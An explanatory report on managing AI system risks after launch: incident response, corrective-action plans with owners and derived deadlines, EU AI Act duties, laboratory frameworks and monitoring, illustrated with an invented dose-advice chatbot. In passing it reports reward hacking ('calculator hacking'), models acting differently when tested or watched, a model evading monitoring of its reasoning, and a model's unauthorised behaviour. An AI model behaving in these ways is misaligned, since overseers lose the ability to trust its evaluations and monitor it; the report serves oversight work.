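# Managing the risks of AI systems after launch: deadlines, corrective action and continued monitoring

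## Why risks remain after an AI system is launched

Post-launch risk management means finding and correcting the harms that an AI system causes once people use it. This is mainly the responsibility of the provider, the organisation that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. It is partly the responsibility of deployers, the organisations that use the system in their own work or offer it to their own users. Makers of medicines and cars have done comparable work for decades, but the practice is new for AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on the subject in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on these workshops and a review of 87 papers, and concluded that best practices, validated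 methods and even a common vocabulary were still at an early stage.

Providers often test AI systems at length before launch, but risks remain partly because tests can miss rare faults that cause regular harm at scale. For example, a chatbot that holds 20 million conversations a day and causes harm in one in 10 million would cause two harms a day on average, or about 730 a year. A tester who ran 10,000 trial conversations would have a one in a thousand chance of finding the fault. A 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations, as many as the public would have with the chatbot in a day and a half.

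*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that "risk" has two standard meanings. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. The safety definition suits a product that can hurt someone. Under that definition, the chatbot's figure of one in 10 million covers only the probability of harm, and its risk also depends on severity, such as whether the harm is a spoiled dinner or an overdose.

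Risk management aims to reduce the probability and severity of harm to an acceptable level. Residual risk is the risk that remains after these efforts and that the provider knowingly accepts. Suppose a chatbot causes two harms a day. The provider has accepted this risk only if it estimated the rate before launch and judged the chatbot worth having anyway. A provider that never looked would face the same harms after launch, but could not have prepared a specific response to them.

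### What the provider can see and change

How much a provider can do about a problem found after launch depends on how it released the system. With a hosted chatbot, the provider runs the model on its own computers and users reach it through a website or an app. The provider can examine conversations, within the limits of privacy law and its own promises. It can also change nearly everything at short notice, including the model, the filters, and the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation). It can even block access from a whole country, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the national data protection authority. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a taxonomy of real responses to AI incidents, includes this case.

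Even measurements taken from real use after launch can be incomplete. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT traffic, but only in conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models. It also excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts and any conversation with a file attached.

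The provider of an AI system sees even less of its effects when the system is part of another company's product. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service assistant that sends each customer's question to the provider's model over the internet. The provider still runs the model and can replace it, but the bank writes the instructions, chooses the documents and tools, and knows the customers. Only the bank can find out whether somebody lost money by following the assistant's advice, if anyone can. Citing a 2024 index of developers' transparency, Rao and colleagues note that developers do not know how others use their model unless the deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on. Changing the model is also difficult, because a new version that fixes one fault may disrupt a product that the bank tested with the old one.

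An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its weights, the numbers produced by training, are public. Two recent examples from NIST's evaluation work are DeepSeek V4 Pro, which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. The provider of such a model cannot see conversations on other people's machines or switch off the copies running there. It can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it cannot make users adopt the correction. If the chatbot in the example ran on downloaded weights, its provider would not know that there had been 20 million conversations.

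Many providers release the same model in more than one form, so repairing the hosted version may leave thousands of unrepaired copies elsewhere. A provider's choice of how to release a model therefore also determines which corrections will be possible later, and the provider makes that choice when it knows least about how the system behaves in use.

### Why risks appear late

Tests cover only a small share of the queries a system receives after launch. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. They sampled many answers to each query and found that queries which nearly always produce a harmless answer often have a small chance of producing a harmful one. These chances add up over many queries. If every query has the same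 probability p of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 10 million and the invented chatbot answers 20 million queries a day, it will give at least one harmful answer on about six days in seven.

Jones and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method that extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test to a larger number of queries. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. This is better than waiting to see what happens after launch. But the chatbot has 90,000 conversations in under seven minutes, and the method assumes that test queries resemble the ones people will send.

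Williams and colleagues challenged that assumption. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A second model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Models can behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, but using prompts from real use avoided most of this distortion. The forecast rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

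Researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, but they later measured 35.2. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was a new form of reward hacking (behaviour that earns a good score in training without doing what the developers wanted). In a hypothetical chatbot with 20 million conversations a day and one graded reply in each, the predicted rate would mean 340 cases a day and the measured rate about 7,000. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and the real environment, which better engineering may reduce. Rare faults are harder to address through engineering. The study set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. A fault just below that threshold could occur nearly 600 times a day in the hypothetical chatbot, and a fault that affects one reply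 in 10 million is 300 times rarer still.

Users also find new uses for AI systems. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) compare this to doctors prescribing medicines off-label, for conditions that the makers never tested, except that developers often design generative AI to be open-ended from the start. For instance, a person may start using a general chatbot as a companion and come to depend on it. Each reply may be harmless on its own and the harm may take months to build, so a test that grades single replies would miss it. No list of the ways people might misuse a system can be complete, and Ziosi and colleagues say that most organisations do not systematically make one.

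Updates to the system or its tools can also create risks. If the provider lets a chatbot send e-mail, a wrong address that would previously only have appeared on a screen can now send a customer's file to a stranger. Even small changes may have large effects. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one model than between that model and its successor. They could not isolate the cause, but changes to the system prompt were one possibility. Results from launch day may therefore be out of date a month later.

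Finally, the conditions in which a system is used change. For example, if a health authority lowers the recommended dose of a medicine, a chatbot whose model has not changed may keep giving the old dose, which is now dangerous. A trial with early users brings testing closer to real use, but Jones and colleagues note that it does not deal with changes over time.

More testing before launch would help with tests that are too narrow, but it would do much less about new uses, updates and changed surroundings, because these come after launch. Even a careful provider therefore needs post-market monitoring, the planned collection and analysis of evidence about a product while people are using it.

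### From incident to eradication

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. If a chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a painkiller and the user falls ill, that is an incident. If a pharmacist catches the mistake at the counter, it is a near miss, even though the system has the same fault.

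Definitions of an incident differ. NIST's current guide to incident response in computer security, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses a definition from US law that includes events that "imminently" endanger a system, so some near misses would count as incidents. There is no settled definition for AI incidents, and Rao and colleagues cite work showing that each public database of incidents applies its own criteria. Totals from different databases are therefore hard to compare.

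Corrective action is any step that contains, reduces or removes a risk found in use. Containment is a fast measure that limits harm before anyone has found or removed the cause. When Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed internal data, the company revoked the access token, the digital key that opened the data. It also investigated the possible impact, which *When AI Fails, What's Next?* rightly classifies separately from containment, because understanding a leak is different from stopping it. Eradication removes the cause rather than blocking its effects.

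The term "eradication" came to AI from computer security, where it was in use by 1990. *Responding to computer security incidents* (Schultz, Brown and Longstaff, 1990), a set of guidelines for the US Department of Energy, lists six stages: protection, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and follow-up. To eradicate a virus, staff ran removal software, deleted bogus files, reformatted infected disks and then checked the backups, because many systems were reinfected from their own backups.

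NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (SP 800-61) follows the same order. The draft by Grance, Kent and Kim (2003) already had a section called "Containment, Eradication, and Recovery", and Grance and colleagues published the first full edition in January 2004. The 2012 edition advises deleting the malware, disabling breached accounts, fixing the vulnerabilities that allowed the attack, and restoring the system from clean backups or rebuilding it from scratch.

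This is a reasonable promise for malware, because malware is added to a system that worked without it. An analyst can often find the files, a clean copy usually exists, and a checksum (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) shows whether the restored file matches the original.

Engineers cannot delete a file to remove a fault that a model acquired in training, because the same parameters produce both the harmful answers and the millions of good ones. Weidinger and colleagues note that it is difficult to trace an output back to choices about training data or design. There may also be no earlier version without the fault. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests rollback to "known-safe checkpoints", meaning earlier saved versions of the model, and classes this as containment. That seems right, because an old version is known to be safe only as far as somebody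 has tested it, and a fault that appears once in 10 million conversations may have been there all along. No checksum can show that a behaviour has gone. Engineers would need about 30 million ordinary conversations without harm to say with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 10 million, and even then the repair might not last.

The difference between fixing an AI system and removing a virus is one of degree. When the cause is a badly worded system prompt, a bug in a tool or a false document in the collection that the chatbot searches, engineers can remove it about as thoroughly as they remove a virus. Security staff cannot always fully resolve an incident either. Nelson and colleagues warn that they may need to replace the hardware after an attack by a highly sophisticated intruder, and their edition defines eradication modestly, as mitigating an incident's effects.

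Some AI researchers use "eradication" even more loosely. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents an incident-response system for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with software tools. In one example, an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. The agent deletes the copy, and the system then has it write a rule that blocks similar plans in future. Xiao and colleagues call this last step eradication and report success rates above 95%. The rule may well be useful, but the model is unchanged and can still produce the dangerous plan, so the rule must catch it every time, even when it is worded differently. Under the stricter definition, the rule only blocks the effects, and a provider that reported the cause as "eradicated" would be claiming too much.

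### The cycle of work after launch

NIST used to depict incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues replaced this model in 2025, explaining that it suited a time when incidents were rare and teams usually resolved them within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and teams should share lessons as soon as they have them. AI providers face these same conditions with less guidance. *AI Security Priorities* finds that existing incident response models do not fit the particular risks of the most capable AI systems, and that current practice is fragmented and sometimes improvised.

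Managing the risks of an AI system is a cycle of planning, watching for harm, containing it, removing the cause, verifying the repair, reporting and reassessing, which leads back to the plan. In the painkiller example, the provider decides before launch who is responsible for medical errors and sets its triggers, the conditions that oblige it to act. Some laws require a plan of this kind. Once the chatbot is in use, staff watch for signals, which are evidence that suggests a new or growing harm and calls for investigation. Here the signal is that two pharmacists complain in the same week. The provider contains the harm by blocking questions about doses while engineers look for the cause. They find, say, that an update to the search tool mixed up two tables of doses. They repair it and verify the repair before anyone lifts the block. The provider also reports the incident to those who need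 to know, which may include an authority, deployers and users.

Real cases will not follow this order. A report may be due before the cause is known, and a failed check sends the engineers back to look for another cause. With an open-weight model, most of the containment depends on people other than the provider. Reassessment is the easiest step to skip because the emergency is over by then, but it is when the provider has to ask whether its earlier estimate of the risk was accurate, whether other products could have the same fault, and whether it is still willing to accept the remaining risk.

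## Writing a plan with owners, triggers and deadlines

A post-launch plan lists the known risks, with a named person, a set of measures and a date for each. The provider starts the list before launch and adds any new risks that monitoring reveals.

### What an entry contains

A useful entry records the risk, the evidence for it, its severity, its owner, an interim measure, a permanent measure, a deadline and the proof needed to close the entry. It also names the person who may extend the deadline or accept the residual risk. The provider can settle part of this before launch. For example, the provider of a public chatbot can foresee that people will ask about medicines, so it can choose an owner, set a trigger and build a filter for questions about doses. It can add the evidence, the permanent measure and the deadline only after something goes wrong.

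In the painkiller example, suppose that two pharmacists complain. Staff then go through a week of support messages and find 14 people who fell ill after the chatbot told them to take ten times the right dose. The chatbot held 140 million conversations that week, so the rate is one harm in 10 million conversations, or two a day. The completed entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
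| Risk | The chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a painkiller and the user takes it |
| Trigger | Two credible reports of a wrong dose within seven days |
| Evidence | 14 illnesses in seven days and 140 million conversations; complaints from two pharmacists |
| Severity | All 14 people recovered, but a larger overdose could kill |
| Owner | The head of medical safety, by name, and a named deputy |
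| Interim measure | A filter that declines questions about doses and refers users to a pharmacist; in tests it stopped 90% of the harms |
| Permanent measure | Engineers separate the two tables of doses that the search tool mixed up |
| Deadline | Filter: today. Repair: within 50 days, or within five if the filter does not work. First hospital admission: switch off all answers about medicines |
| Proof of closure | Testers who did not write the repair find no tenfold error with the filter off; 30 million live conversations then bring no new case |
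| Extension or acceptance | The chief risk officer, in writing and on new evidence; neither the owner nor the head of product may do it |

The plan names one person as the owner so that a specific person is accountable if the deadline is missed. The owner also needs the authority to switch on the filter without asking the head of product, whose figures will suffer. Before the engineers start work, the provider writes down what evidence will show that the problem is fixed, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a test that the repair already passes. The owner needs someone else's approval to extend the deadline, because the owner would benefit most from an extension.

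### Deriving the deadline

Many deadlines are round numbers, such as 30 or 90 days. A provider can do better by asking how many further harms it is prepared to see before the repair is finished. Let r be the rate of harm per use and N the number of uses a day, so that the system causes rN harms a day. If an interim measure stops a share c of these, rN(1 − c) remain, and over T days they add up to rN(1 − c)T. Setting this total equal to a tolerance of H harms and solving for the time gives

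T = H / (rN(1 − c)).

For the chatbot, rN is two harms a day. With a tolerance of ten harms and no interim measure, T is five days. A filter that stops 90% of the harms extends T to 50 days, but only if it is in place from the start. If it takes a day to install, two of the ten harms have already happened, the other eight take 40 days, and the deadline falls on day 41. The tolerance sets the latest date for repairing the search tool and is no reason to delay if the engineers can repair it tomorrow.

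The formula uses averages, so a provider that takes the full 50 days should expect ten harms but has about a 42% chance of more than ten. To be 95% sure of having no more than ten, it would have to plan for an average of about six, which shortens the deadline to 31 days, or three days without the filter.

The rate r is usually the least reliable number. With only fourteen cases in a week, random variation means the true rate could be anywhere from about one to three a day, so the five-day deadline could be anything from three days to nine. Underreporting adds a larger error. Most people who feel sick after taking a painkiller do not tell the AI provider, and if only one in five does, the deadline falls from 50 days to ten. Before launch the provider has only a forecast, and the forecast for calculator hacking in ChatGPT was too low by a factor of about 20. The rate may also change before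 the deadline. If somebody publishes a prompt that reliably produces a harmful answer, harms no longer occur at random, and last week's rate is of little use.

The share c should be treated with the same caution. If a filter stops 80% of harms instead of 90%, twice as many get through and the deadline halves. Providers should therefore calculate with cautious values and recalculate as evidence comes in. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its signatories similarly add a safety margin to their risk assessments, to allow for the accuracy of similar past assessments and the possibility that people will get around the safeguards.

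Someone has to choose H, because it can't be calculated. If one illness in a hundred were fatal, tolerating ten illnesses would mean accepting roughly a one in ten chance of a death, and an engineer has no authority to accept that risk on behalf of strangers. A defensible figure would come from a senior person who isn't responsible for the product's growth, after advice from doctors, pharmacists and preferably people who use the chatbot. That person would have to consider the chatbot's benefits to users, since a filter on dose questions also withholds correct answers from people who may then guess. A regulator could also set the figure for a whole industry. For severe harms, a rule may be simpler to set than a number. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life".

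Published frameworks name the people who decide, but not the number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At both companies, the people who run the business also make the final decision to accept the risk.

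For catastrophic harm, the formula gives a deadline of almost zero. Suppose the harm could kill thousands of people and the provider would tolerate at most a one in a thousand chance of it (H = 0.001). At two harms a day, T is 43 seconds, or about seven minutes with the filter. Nobody can repair a model in seven minutes, so the provider has to stop the use at once.

If catastrophes are rarer, at one in 10 trillion conversations, the same tolerance gives the provider 500 days. But to confirm that rate with 95% confidence, the provider would need about 30 trillion conversations without a catastrophe, which would take the chatbot more than 4,000 years. This is a good reason to set limits by what a model can do rather than by a measured rate of harm, as signatories of the European code do when they define their risk tiers.

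### Risks that cannot wait for a correction

If the first failure is irreversible, a plan to correct it after launch is worthless, and having one may make a provider feel entitled to launch. The European code and the laboratories' own policies reflect this objection for the gravest risks. Signatories of the code recognise the "important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment, and undertake to proceed only after finding the risks acceptable. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 rules out deploying a model with "High" capabilities until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI systems whose acts of sabotage could plausibly cause a large, irreversible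 increase in the chance of a later global catastrophe.

Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

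The case for gradual release is that some things can only be learned from use. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described how its platform safety teams monitor its models in production and pass on what they learn to the teams that work on safety at earlier stages. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that monitoring after deployment is often a better way to deal with the risks of harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, than evaluations before it. This is plausible because the success of an influence campaign depends on how the public reacts, which a developer cannot observe in a laboratory.

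The same framework treats the abilities that testers draw out of a model as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. Both sides can use this point, because if tests understate what a model can do, a provider has more to learn from release, but the release is also more dangerous than it looks.

Releasing the chatbot gradually would reduce the number of people harmed while staff notice a problem and respond. Suppose the provider first opens it to 1% of users, so that it holds 200,000 conversations a day and causes a harm every 50 days on average. If staff need ten days to notice a harm and respond, most likely nobody falls ill during that time, compared with about 20 people at full scale. However, the provider would take longer to find the fault. It needs 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it, which would take 150 days instead of a day and a half. In either case, it should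 expect about three harms over those conversations.

A provider can learn about a type of harm from its system's use only after a few cases have occurred. It may be able to justify allowing those cases if the harm is a passing illness, but not if it is a pandemic.

Gradual release can give staff time to strengthen safeguards when milder incidents precede a catastrophe. For example, they may see a hundred clumsy attempts to get help with a weapon before a competent one. This is a good argument for gradual release for many kinds of misuse, but it is weaker for a model that hides what it is doing. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A first month without visible incidents would be little evidence that such a model is safe.

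Anthropic has a different argument for going ahead. If one developer paused to implement safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic therefore no longer promises to bring its own models' risks down to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do. The argument may well be right, but every developer can make it about the others, and going ahead for this reason doesn't make the risk any more reversible. As a check, if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report.

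The two positions are compatible if the provider first separates irreversible harms from those it can repair after launch. The European code lists staged access among its safety measures, such as limiting access to vetted users, widening it as monitoring results come in, and not publishing the weights at first. Signatories still have to find the risks acceptable before they begin. In the plan, an entry for an irreversible harm would have a condition to meet before launch instead of a repair date after it, and an instruction to stop if the condition later fails. More harms are irreversible when the provider publishes the weights, because it cannot recall the weights.

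### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after they go on the market. The European Commission's *Article 72* page reproduces this rule as amended in July 2026. High-risk systems include those for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement, listed in Annex III, and those that are part of products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, under Annex I. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks, and check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. They must base this work on a monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation.

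Post-market monitoring is meant to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, according to the definition that accompanies the EU AI Act's *Chapter IX*. But Article 72 itself does not require a named owner, a date for each repair or a test for deciding when a problem is closed. A provider could therefore comply with the article by planning how to gather data without planning how to act on them.

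Official instructions might have filled this gap by now. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template and a list of the plan's contents by February 2, 2026. The AI Omnibus amendment replaced this with weaker guidance that includes a template and is due 19 months later, by September 2, 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delays to late technical standards and a wish to reduce administrative burdens.

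The duties for high-risk systems have also been postponed. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 for the systems in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for those in Annex I, so the first group will have three months between the guidance and the duty. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, and the monitoring duty, Article 72, is in Chapter IX. Even so, Article 72 has little to apply to until the Chapter III rules take effect, because they determine which systems are high-risk and set the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for the related duties of providers.

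The invented chatbot would probably not count as high-risk, because answering the public's questions is not one of the listed purposes. If its model were among the most capable on the market, the provider would have duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with them. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these duties.

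The code comes closer to a real plan than Article 72 does. In a report written before release, a signatory explains why the model's risks are acceptable and states the foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold. These conditions are triggers, and for the chatbot they might include the dose filter stopping less than 80% of test cases or the provider giving the chatbot access to e-mail.

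Signatories continue the assessment after release by monitoring the model in use and running lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by time, computing power or the number of people with access. They update the report if one of the stated conditions is met, if the model's abilities, tools or uses change materially, or after a serious incident or near miss, even one that involves a similar model from another company. If the change is deliberate, such as a new tool, they have to complete the update and a full risk assessment before they release the change.

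For their most capable models, signatories also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. They may skip an update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and tools have not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one they have already assessed. At least every 12 months, they review the whole framework to check whether it is adequate and whether they have followed it. If they find a risk that they will not follow it in future, they draw up a remediation plan.

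Signatories also assign owners. An executive such as the head of research or of product can be responsible for a risk, but a different executive, who must not run either area, has to monitor how the risk is managed. The code sets fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents but none for repairs, so a provider that wants a repair deadline has to set its own. Signatories only have to address incidents "as appropriate" and update their reports within "a reasonable amount of time". They have to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risks are no longer acceptable, but only "as necessary" and with no set date.

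### How one laboratory's framework compares

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises how the company intends to comply with the code, and follows the code closely in most places. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that judgement might stop being valid. It does not deploy a model if the residual risk is too high, and it reviews the framework at least once every 12 months.

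The code's commitments are worded more firmly than OpenAI's. Signatories of the code commit to updating the report on their most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI commits only to "determine whether to update" it every six months. One of the code's exceptions requires that the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have all stayed the same, while OpenAI's version mentions only material changes in capabilities. If a model became more inclined to deceive but no more capable, the code's exception would not apply, but OpenAI's could. However, OpenAI also promises an update whenever it has reason to think that the case for accepting the risks has been seriously weakened. Signatories of the code "will" also conduct lighter evaluations at trigger points, whereas OpenAI "may from time to time" do so.

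OpenAI's incident response plan has procedures for judging severity, containing the harm, finding the root cause and following up on open actions. The public description gives no time limits for these steps except the legal deadlines for reporting. Anthropic's policy sets more deadlines, but they are for analysis: a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed publicly.

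Neither company's framework would produce an entry for the painkiller fault. OpenAI's covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A fault that makes two people ill a day, or 730 a year, is far less severe than that. OpenAI's incident plan has a wider scope and might well cover it. Still, a provider needs a plan for ordinary harms as well as catastrophes, and the published frameworks mostly address catastrophes.

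The criteria can also change while the plan is running. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On the same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework that contains the threshold. New evidence can justify rewriting a rule, but a company that revises a threshold just as a model approaches it should publish the old and new versions side by side so that outsiders can see whether the rule became looser.

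### How plans fail

Few providers publish enough for outsiders to check whether they meet their deadlines. Anthropic is an exception. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap includes dated goals and a log of changes, and its *Previous goals* keeps the old versions. The goals are to improve safeguards and security, not to repair particular harms, but they can go wrong in the same ways as entries in a plan.

A plan can fail because nobody is assigned to carry it out. In the painkiller example, the medical team might assume that the search team is repairing the dose tables, while the search team waits for the medical team to say which table is right. The roadmap that Anthropic updated in October 2026 gives every current goal a target date. The company says that many of these goals need people from different departments to work together, but the public version lists no owners. The full version, which employees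 can read, may list them.

Extensions are harder to judge. Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of a project on extreme security measures by May 15, 2026. Ten days before that date, it moved the target to September 30 so that it could use the people and resources for a broader security goal that it expected to bring greater benefits. That is a sensible way to choose between projects, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, but it would not be a good enough reason to delay fixing a harm that is already happening. Under the deadline formula, an extension needs evidence that changes r, N, c or H. If new tests show that the dose filter stops 95% of harms instead of 90%, the chatbot's deadline moves from 50 days to 100. Engineers being busy with other work would not justify an extension, because people would keep falling ill at the same rate.

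In an earlier case, Anthropic loosened a deadline after missing it. In a review of its first year under the policy, the company found that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The three-day delay did little harm and the reason for the extension may be sound, but the change also doubled the time allowed between checks.

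Two goals that Anthropic closed in October 2026 show the difference a test makes. For one, it had promised to develop an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic compared the two on eight questions and three generations of safeguards. Its automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only biological weapons, although the goal had also named chemical ones. But the company had said in advance what it would compare, so critics have a specific result to dispute.

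The other goal was the delayed security project, which Anthropic described as "broadly achieved". The company had built prototypes and an inventory of the controls it needed, but had not focused on the physical security measures in the plan. Without a test set in advance, outsiders cannot judge whether "broadly" is fair. A plan for harms that arise in use would need a separate entry for the missing part, with a new date or the signature of the person who accepts the remaining risk.

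Anthropic also retired a goal on checking its models against its published principles. Part of that goal was a review of training data, which the company stopped running routinely because it found nothing that other reviews had missed. A repeat on a sample again found nothing. The review may have been redundant, or it may have been unable to detect the problems it was meant to find. The company could test this by planting known faults in the data and counting how many the review detects.

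Missing a goal has few formal consequences. Anthropic calls its goals "not hard commitments", and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes the company's view that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. This pressure works only on public goals. In March 2026 Anthropic finished a study of how long it should keep customers' data for safety purposes. In May it decided not to set a new public goal with a date, reasoning that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. Those processes may be enough, but outsiders cannot check whether a company meets a deadline they do not know about.

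## Finding harms while a system is in use

A trigger works only if somebody notices that its condition has been met. The painkiller plan requires the provider to act after two credible reports of a wrong dose within seven days, so it depends on two people reporting the problem. Nobody at the provider sees the harm, because it happens in somebody's home after the conversation has ended. Staff have to infer it from conversations, tests and reports, and a fault that is obvious in one of these may not show up in the others.

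### What there is to monitor

Rao and colleagues tried to cover the whole field of monitoring for NIST. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 people from universities, civil society and industry, and one with 157 attendees. Reviewers then sorted the attendees' remarks, and excerpts from the literature, into six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below applies each category to the invented chatbot.

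| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of dose questions it answers correctly |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | How often the search tool fails to respond |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether users check a dose before taking it |
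| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to get around the dose filter |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Whether its medical answers meet the rules on health advice |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people stop consulting pharmacists |

A provider that monitors only some of these can miss a serious fault. For example, an operational dashboard would show that the reply containing the tenfold dose came quickly from a healthy server, but not that the dose was wrong.

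Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, where security was more prominent. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. Attendees repeatedly asked for guidance. They had no trusted standards for methods or tools, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Many systems lack a reliable set of correct answers to grade their output against, and companies have little incentive to tell each other about incidents. Attendees did not know how to detect a model that behaves well only when watched, or how to track the effects of open-weight models. One found it unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. Assigning an owner and a deadline is meant to solve this problem.

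These findings show what practitioners find hard, but Rao and colleagues did not measure how well anyone's monitoring works. Their literature review also stopped in June 2025, before the laboratories published most of their accounts of monitoring.

The European Commission's code of practice gives eleven examples of monitoring methods. Five gather information from people: end-user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, bug bounties and regular talks with people the model affects. Three rely on public work or sources: community-run evaluations and leaderboards, scientific studies with outsiders, and searches of software repositories, known malware, forums and social media. The last three use information held mostly by the provider: privacy-preserving logs, records of usage rule violations, and aspects of the model that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning.

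Signatories must consider these examples, but the code does not specify how much traffic they must check or how quickly they should find a harm. If they run products built on their own model, they must also monitor the model in those products. The provider of an open-weight model has few logs to analyse, so it relies mainly on the public sources and on what people report.

### How long a harm can stay hidden

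Staff can check a live system by continuing to test it. They send questions through the same website that the public uses, so that the tests include the filters, the system prompt and the search tool, and they repeat the questions after every update. If staff write the questions themselves, the tests don't intrude on anyone's privacy. This is a good way to notice when the system suddenly starts answering a common question wrongly.

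Testing is a poor way to find rare faults. If n independent tests produce no harm, the highest rate r still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n, known to statisticians as the rule of three. After 30,000 clean tests, the chatbot could still be causing harm in up to one conversation in 10,000, or 2,000 harms a day, when the true figure is two. A team that ran 30,000 new tests every day would need 1,000 days of clean results to bring the limit down to one in 10 million, and the chatbot would have to stay the same throughout.

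Staff need fewer tests if they know which conversations to check. Suppose that 1% of conversations, or 200,000 a day, concern doses of medicines. All the painkiller harms occur in these conversations, so the rate among them is one in 100,000, and 300,000 tests are enough instead of 30 million. But this helps only with harms that somebody has already thought of.

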